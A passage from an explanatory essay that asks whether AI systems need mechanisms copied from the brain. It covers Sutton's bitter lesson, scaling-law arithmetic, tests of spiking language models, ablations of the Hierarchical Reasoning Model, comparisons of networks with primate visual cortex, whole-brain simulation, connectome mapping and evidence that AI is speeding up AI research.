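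The mathematical results of 2026 fit Sutton's argument well. The same kind of model worked on fluids, prime numbers and logic, and OpenAI tackled its hardest problem by running thousands of copies of a model. A follower of Sutton would expect copying dendrites and inborn drives to prove unnecessary, as hand-written chess rules did.

But several of the methods that won were first borrowed from biology, including the artificial neuron. The small filters in convolutional networks derive from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discovery that cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to small patches of the scene. Sutton's own work on reinforcement learning, with Andrew Barto, grew partly out of models of how animals learn to expect a reward. In each case engineers kept a general principle and dropped most of the biological detail, and the brain may use other principles that they haven't found.

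The bitter lesson is also about human knowledge of particular problems, and a better learning rule is not that kind of knowledge. Backpropagation was a better rule, and it succeeded because it let networks use more computation. If the cortex has a rule that learns more from each example, adopting it would be another case of the bitter lesson. The lesson is a stronger argument against writing out hundreds of inborn rewards by hand than against Zador's compact wiring rules, because Shuvaev and colleagues had a network learn those rules.

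Sutton's examples also come from a period when computation was the main limit and kept getting cheaper. If companies run short of good text, a method that uses more computation to learn from less data could work better. In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton pointed out that language models absorb much human knowledge from their training text. For this reason, he thinks systems that learn from their own experience may eventually outperform them.

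### Could present systems find the better algorithm?

If today's systems can do AI research, they might find a better learning algorithm, so engineers may not have to discover the missing principle themselves. This could happen even if today's systems could never become generally intelligent on their own, much as natural selection produced the brain without being intelligent itself.

Patel thinks current AI systems are even better suited to AI research than to mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, so a long list of settled conjectures is of limited use to them, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that work. Patel's example is the transformer, introduced in 2017. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented it two years earlier, because many had already seen the value of attention, the mechanism that lets a network draw on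 any earlier part of a text. A system that kept trying combinations of known ideas might have found the transformer sooner.

AI already appears to be speeding up AI research, though the evidence varies between companies. After three months inside Anthropic, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from using AI in the research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Patel cites Anthropic's own estimate that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February 2026. This at least suggests that models can now carry out long software tasks without constant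 direction.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Both findings may be right, because the companies use AI differently and METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where the models are strongest. Faster coding also helps little if researchers then have to wait for a free computer to test the code.

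Neither report shows that AI is finding more sample-efficient algorithms. In the debate that Patel hosted, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expected the data inefficiency of current systems to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI research is fully automated. He thinks that full automation is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. Erdil gave a 10 to 20% chance that, over the next three years, better AI and faster research would accelerate each other enough to produce something like ten years of progress in six months.

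One objection is that AI can improve only what people can already measure. This is a serious problem for general intelligence, but sample efficiency is fairly easy to measure. Researchers can fix the training data and see which algorithm reaches the lowest loss on new text.

A computer can check most proofs quickly, but testing a new learning rule requires training a network, which can take a lot of computation. Small networks take less, but their results can be misleading. Direct feedback alignment, for instance, works on small problems but failed almost completely on a transformer. An automated researcher would therefore need either a great deal of computation or a good way to predict from small runs what will work in large ones.

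An algorithm found by such a search would support the third premise only if it resembled something in the brain. In that case, a system built from simplified algorithms would have recovered a feature of the brain that those algorithms leave out.

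## Experiments that can show whether the missing biology matters

To test a proposal to copy a mechanism from the brain, researchers can add the mechanism to an ordinary network, keep everything else the same, and see whether the network learns better. The test is the same whether a person or an AI system made the proposal.

To keep everything else the same, researchers need to train both networks on the same data with the same amount of computation. They also need to spend equal effort tuning settings such as the size of the training steps, because inventors tend to tune a new design more carefully than the standard one. Two runs of the same network end up slightly different, so each design needs several runs.

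The comparison should also cover several scales, because a test at one scale can't show whether a gain grows or shrinks as networks learn more, and much of this dispute depends on which it does.

### How a gain changes with scale

Suppose that the avoidable part of a network's error, the part that more data can remove, depends on the number of training tokens, D:

error = A / Dᵇ

In the original Chinchilla law, b was 0.28. If a mechanism halved A, it would halve the error at every scale, and an ordinary network would need 2^(1/0.28), or about 12, times as much data to match it. If a mechanism instead left A unchanged and raised b to 0.35, an ordinary network would need D^1.25 tokens to match its performance on D tokens, which is D^0.25 times as many.

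| Training tokens | Data needed to match a halved error | Data needed to match b = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 times as much | about 30 times as much |
| 1 billion | 12 times as much | about 180 times as much |
| 1 trillion | 12 times as much | 1,000 times as much |

A 12-fold saving is worth a lot of money, but a company without the mechanism could still reach the same error by collecting more data. If the mechanism raises b, the disadvantage of leaving it out keeps growing the more there is to learn. Only an increase in b suggests that the ordinary algorithm lacks something fundamental.

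Under the formula, a mechanism that reduced the error by the same factor at every scale would have to reduce it about 21-fold to explain the 50,000-fold gap between a model's training text and the language a person hears. A mechanism that raised b instead would have to raise it to about 0.44. Both figures are rough, because prediction error is a poor measure of skill.

The table assumes A is the same for both values of b. If the two networks instead performed equally well at a billion tokens, then at a trillion tokens the higher b would help only as much as having 5.6 times the data. At a million tokens the mechanism would look harmful, because a network with it would do only as well as an ordinary one with less than a fifth of the data. Researchers who ran only a small test could therefore reject the mechanism that matters most at large scale.

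A change in b is also easy to misread, because it can come from the data rather than the learning rule. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that scaling exponents changed steadily when networks were trained on text from simpler and simpler language models. Comparisons therefore need identical data. A mechanism that filters what a learner sees, as the retina does, might change b without improving the learning rule.

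### Spikes in language models

*Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (Saunders, Ren and He, 2026) comes closest so far to a fair test of spikes at several scales. It compared a transformer with two versions of RWKV, a network that reads text using a running memory instead of looking back over all the earlier tokens. One version was ordinary, and the other used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which pass on only a 0 or a 1. Backpropagation needs a slope, and the jump from 0 to 1 has no useful one, so training used the slope of a smooth curve instead.

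The researchers trained all the models on the same text with the same schedule, and tuned the step size separately for each type. At each of four computation budgets, they trained models of several sizes and estimated the lowest loss achievable within that budget.

| Operations | Loss, transformer | Loss, ordinary RWKV | Loss, spiking RWKV | Added by spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.195 | 3.363 | 3.701 | 0.338 |
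| 10¹⁸ | 3.012 | 3.177 | 3.482 | 0.305 |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.878 | 3.030 | 3.296 | 0.266 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.671 | 2.835 | 3.061 | 0.225 |

Adding spikes to RWKV raised the loss at every compute budget. Even at the largest budget, the spiking model typically gave the correct token about 20% less probability than ordinary RWKV. Interpolating between these results suggests the spiking model needed roughly four to seven times as much computation to match ordinary RWKV's loss.

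The gap in the last column shrinks steadily, but it would do so even if spikes always raised the avoidable loss by the same percentage. This is because text is partly unpredictable, so both losses are falling towards the same floor, and only the loss above that floor is avoidable. If the floor is 1.7, about what Hoffmann and colleagues estimated for their own text, the spiking model's avoidable loss is about 20% higher than ordinary RWKV's at all four budgets. If the floor is lower, spiking models are slowly catching up, and if it is much higher, they are falling behind. Nobody knows the floor for this text well enough to say which.

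The experiment was also small. Its largest comparison used about a hundred-millionth of the computation that one of the biggest data centres could supply in three months. Saunders and colleagues ran each non-spiking model only once, although repeated runs of the spiking ones differed by at most 0.003. Their estimate of the exponent for how the best model size grows with computation ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, depending only on which parameters they counted. Someone comparing exponents from two studies could easily mistake a difference in counting for a better algorithm.

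Comparing models at equal computation may be the wrong way to judge spikes, because their main appeal is that they save energy. On a suitable chip, a neuron that outputs 0 causes no further arithmetic. Text also has no natural timing, so a neuron's sensitivity to timing may have been of little use.

Much larger spiking models exist, but it is harder to tell what the spikes contribute to them. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presented models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters that needed only about 2% of the usual training data. Both started from Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer that had already trained on 18 trillion tokens, and then trained on roughly 150 billion more. The 2% is therefore the data needed to convert a trained model, not the data a spiking network needs to learn a language.

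The main benchmark results for these models also come from versions without spikes. In a separate test, the researchers turned spikes on and stored the weights as 8-bit numbers. The average score fell from 70.0% to 68.8% for the smaller model and from 73.0% to 71.3% for the larger one. The model and its training were the same in both conditions, so this is good evidence that spikes do little harm to a trained network. But the test can't show whether spikes help or hinder learning, because they were turned on after training. The neurons are also a very loose copy of real ones. Their charge doesn't leak away, and on ordinary chips the model calculates with whole numbers.

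The energy savings are also estimates. The researchers used published figures for single operations to calculate that spikes would cut the energy for arithmetic by 85% compared with ordinary 8-bit numbers. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) simulated the hardware for a later model and found a smaller power saving, about 47%, with a 0.69% drop in performance. This supports the energy part of the efficiency claim, but halving the power would close very little of the gap between a data centre and a brain.

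### Taking a brain-inspired model apart

Researchers can also remove a brain-inspired part from a system that has one, which is called an ablation. Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a Singapore laboratory, released a good candidate for this in June 2025, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It has a slow module that plans and a fast one that works out details, an arrangement inspired by the different speeds at which parts of the brain process information. Sapient reported that HRM scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. HRM had only 27 million parameters and had trained on about 1,000 puzzles.

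ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirmed that HRM was impressive for its size, scoring 32% on hidden puzzles. The team then changed one part of the model at a time and tested each version on the public puzzles.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | at most about 5 points lower |
| Let the model revise its answer once instead of never | 13 points higher |
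| Allow eight passes instead of one | about twice as high |
| Train only on the examples in the 400 test puzzles, without 560 others | 31% instead of 41% |
| Make 300 rotated, flipped or recoloured copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | almost unchanged |

HRM gained a lot from repeated revision but little from its two-speed design. If anything, the comparison with the transformer favoured HRM, because HRM used more computation and the team didn't tune the transformer's settings.

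Revision in HRM is arguably a biological idea too, since many of the brain's connections carry signals back to earlier stages, and Sapient described the loop in similar terms. But ARC Prize notes that an earlier design, the Universal Transformer, already had such a loop. An ablation can show which part of a model improves performance, but not whether engineers had to get the idea for that part from biology.

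Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model then replaced the two modules with a single network of 7 million parameters, about a quarter as many as HRM has. ARC Prize lists its score on ARC-AGI-1 as 45%. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that it scored 7.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, slightly better than HRM's 5%.

The newer model's name is also a poor guide to what makes it work. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that the model reaches most of its accuracy at the first recursion step, and that voting among 1,000 answers adds 10.75 percentage points. Replacing the label that identifies each puzzle with a blank reduced accuracy to zero. HRM also relies on such labels, so neither model can attempt a puzzle it has not trained on.

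These results are good evidence that two-speed processing does not explain HRM's score. They are weaker evidence about two-speed processing in general, because the experiments used very small networks on a single kind of puzzle. Separating fast and slow processes might matter more in a system that has to keep learning for months.

### Do better networks become more like brains?

If networks need the brain's methods to match its abilities, they should become more brain-like inside as their behaviour becomes more like ours. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) examined this for object recognition in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. They trained more than 600 networks that varied in design, size and amount of training data, and compared them with measurements from primates.

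For the neural comparison, they used recordings from four visual areas of the brain while animals looked at pictures. They fitted a weighted sum of a network's activities to each recording using 90% of the pictures, then tested how well it predicted the responses to the rest. For behaviour, they compared the mistakes. A network scores well if it confuses the same kinds of object that primates do, whatever its overall accuracy. A score of 1 is the best possible on either measure. The fitted curves were:

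behavioural match = 1 − 1.4 / C^0.06

neural match = 0.48 − 0.55 / C^0.16

C is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. The behavioural match keeps rising towards 1, while the neural match levels off at 0.48. Networks that learned without labels showed the same pattern, so training on labelled pictures is not the only cause of the levelling off.

In this task, networks became more like primates in their mistakes without becoming much more like them internally. This counts against the idea that human-like behaviour requires brain-like processing. But the behavioural match rises very slowly with more computation. If the curve holds, the match would reach 0.9 only at about 10³² operations, roughly 100,000 times what one of the largest data centres could do in three months. The researchers warn that their curves may not hold outside the range they tested. Recognising objects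 in pictures is also only a small part of intelligence.

Part of the neural ceiling may come from how it is measured. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) extended the work to eight sets of recordings, including human brain scans. More pretraining again stopped helping on all of them. Using more recordings to fit the link between network and brain helped most, and the match kept improving as data was added. Training the networks partly on brain recordings usually helped a little too. So 0.48 is not a fixed limit on how closely an artificial network can resemble a visual cortex.

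The same experiments include a brain-inspired design, CORnet-S, whose layers feed signals back into themselves. With little training data, it resembled the brain more closely than most other networks. With more data the others narrowed the gap, and at large scale some vision transformers overtook it. Its structure gave it a useful inductive bias, but the other networks could make up for lacking it by learning from more images. A gain that fades like this at most supports the efficiency claim, though the researchers measured resemblance to the brain rather than skill.

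### What passes from neuroscience to AI

Formal tests cover only a few mechanisms, but what AI researchers have chosen to borrow from neuroscience is also evidence. In October 2026, the neuroscientist Renato Duarte published an analysis of citations between the two fields. The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) reports that the connection is real and growing but narrow. Neuroscience mostly gets tools from AI, and much of what AI borrows in return is classical concepts. Duarte writes that the actual mechanisms behind AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little."

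One of two replies listed on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page argues that citations may underestimate what neuroscience gave to AI, because people who moved between the fields carried ideas with them. The other points to the rising number of AI papers inspired by neuroscience, and to design choices in current systems that resemble supposed properties of the brain. The resemblance alone doesn't show that engineers borrowed these designs from neuroscience, since they may have reached them independently.

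Neuroscience may have little influence on AI because engineers don't need more biology, or because neuroscientists don't yet understand the parts that engineers need. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* leans towards the first explanation. It points out that transformers are powerful despite being very unlike brains, and predicts that AI will keep moving away from neuroscience. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) suggests that neuroscience may still reveal something useful to AI in the long term.

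Whether the missing biology matters probably depends on the mechanism. Neuroscientists have understood spikes for a long time and know a good deal about dendrites. Engineers have tried both, and so far the main benefits have been lower energy use, less communication or fewer parameters. The fact that neither has been widely adopted is some evidence that large networks can learn without them, but this evidence is incomplete because today's chips may hide the advantages of sparse signals.

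Engineers can't have tried the cortex's learning rule and objectives and found them useless, because nobody knows what they are. In his interview with Patel, Marblestone said that the open questions are hard to separate. Researchers don't know whether the cortex uses something like backpropagation, what it predicts or how its areas are connected, so they can't easily tell which of these explains its efficiency. He also mentioned a project, based on the neuroscientist Doris Tsao's work, to build vision systems with built-in assumptions that objects have surfaces and can hide one another. If such a system needed less training, researchers could measure whether its advantage lasted with more data.

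### Removing details from a simulated brain

Adding biology to an artificial network tests only the mechanisms that someone has thought of. A simulation of a whole brain would allow the opposite experiment, which starts with everything and removes details one at a time:

1. Simulate an animal's brain in enough detail that the simulation learns as the animal does. A simulated fly, for example, should learn to avoid a smell in about as many trials as a real one.
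2. Simplify one thing, such as replacing each neuron's dendrites with a single point.
3. Readjust the remaining settings, with the same effort each time.
4. Measure how many trials the simplified brain needs, on several tasks of different difficulty.

The readjustment is essential because a simulation may stop learning without a detail that a different design wouldn't need, just as a radio may stop working without a part that other radios don't have. Removing details one at a time could also miss some that matter. If either of two mechanisms can do a job, the simulation will keep learning until both are removed. But testing every combination of just ten details would require 1,024 versions of the simulation.

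A result from a fly might not apply to people, so researchers would want to repeat the experiment in larger brains. If a biological detail made no difference in a fly but halved the number of trials a mouse needed to learn a task, that would be a reason to expect it to matter more in humans.

Nobody has yet published a whole-brain simulation that passes the first step. The fly model of Shiu and colleagues has the right wiring, but its synapses never change. Simulations of mammal brains are further away, and their history is discouraging. The Human Brain Project, a ten-year European programme with a budget of about a billion euros, began with large simulations of rodent and human brains as its most prominent goal. Mineault (2026) recounts in *The Future of the Brain, past and present* that the project's leader, Henry Markram, promised too much and lost his position in 2015, and that the project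 then turned partly towards building software and databases for neuroscience.

The main scientific problem was missing measurements. Mineault quotes the neuroscientist Matteo Carandini, who doubted that adding all the subcellular details to a vast simulation would explain much, and noted that most of those details were unknown. A simulation with guessed details can't show which real ones matter. Reviewers of a recent paper from the collaboration thought its results were solid but could probably have come from a much smaller part of the model. This suggests that much of the detail was unnecessary for those results, but the paper did not test learning.

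### Reading a learning rule from a brain map

Mapping the brain's connections has progressed faster. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with roughly half a billion synapses, along with recordings of activity from many of the same neurons. Newer methods may make such maps easier to produce. PRISM, which Mineault mentions, labels neurons with molecular barcodes and expands the tissue, which makes the tangled branches easier to trace.

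A map shows synapses at a single moment, but it may contain traces of the learning rule that changed them. Sometimes one neuron forms two synapses on the same branch of another. Both synapses have had the same activity on each side, so a rule that depends only on that activity, such as a Hebbian rule, should leave them equally strong. In 2015, Thomas Bartol, Terrence Sejnowski and colleagues found that such pairs in a tiny block of rat hippocampus were nearly the same size, and larger synapses are generally stronger. This fits a Hebbian rule, but also any rule that adds a teaching signal shared by the whole branch.

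Maps could also provide evidence about the weight transport problem. Textbook backpropagation needs feedback connections that match the forward ones, while feedback alignment would produce only a rough match. Finding no match at all would therefore be strong evidence against the textbook form. A close match would be harder to interpret, because simple Hebbian learning strengthens the connections in both directions whenever two neurons are active together, which also tends to make them equal.

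A more decisive experiment would record the activity of many neurons while an animal learned a task, measure how the strengths of their synapses changed, and test which learning rule predicted those changes in animals not used to choose the rule. Francioni and colleagues recorded signals that differ between neurons while animals learned, but they did not measure the synapses. Electron microscopes can map synapses in great detail only after the animal is dead, so researchers cannot use them to map the same circuit before and after learning. Researchers can watch a limited number of synapses in living animals. They can also compare maps from trained and untrained animals, but individual brains differ so much that small effects of training would be hard to find.

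If these methods did reveal a rule, researchers could put it into an artificial network and compare it with backpropagation at several scales.

### Which result would support which claim

The table assumes fair comparisons in which the result holds on repeated runs.

| Result | What it would mean for the argument |
|---|---|
| A mechanism cuts the avoidable error by the same proportion at every scale | Supports the efficiency claim. Ordinary networks could still catch up with a fixed multiple of the data or computation. |
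| A mechanism raises the exponent b | Supports the third premise and a strong form of the efficiency claim. It would support the impossibility claim only if ordinary networks also stopped improving. |
| A mechanism helps small networks, but its advantage disappears at scale | Weakens the case that large systems need it. It may still be useful where data are scarce. |
| A mechanism leaves learning unchanged but saves energy | Supports the efficiency claim for energy only. |
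| Ordinary networks level off below human ability on some tasks however much they scale, and a mechanism lets them continue | Supports the impossibility claim for the algorithms tested, and the scope claim for those tasks. |
| More data and computation bring those tasks up to human level without the mechanism | Weakens the scope claim, and refutes the impossibility claim if no other human tasks lag behind. |
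| A simulated brain learns equally well without a detail, after readjustment | Weakens the case for copying that detail, at least for the species and tasks tested. |
| A simulated brain learns much more slowly without a detail, even after readjustment | Makes the detail a good candidate for artificial networks, though a different design might not need it. |
| The cortex turns out to use a rule close to backpropagation | Weakens the case that the learning rule is the missing part, and points towards objectives, wiring or size. |
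| The cortex turns out to use a different rule that beats backpropagation at large scale | Supports the third premise. How the advantage changes with scale would show whether it supports more than the efficiency claim. |
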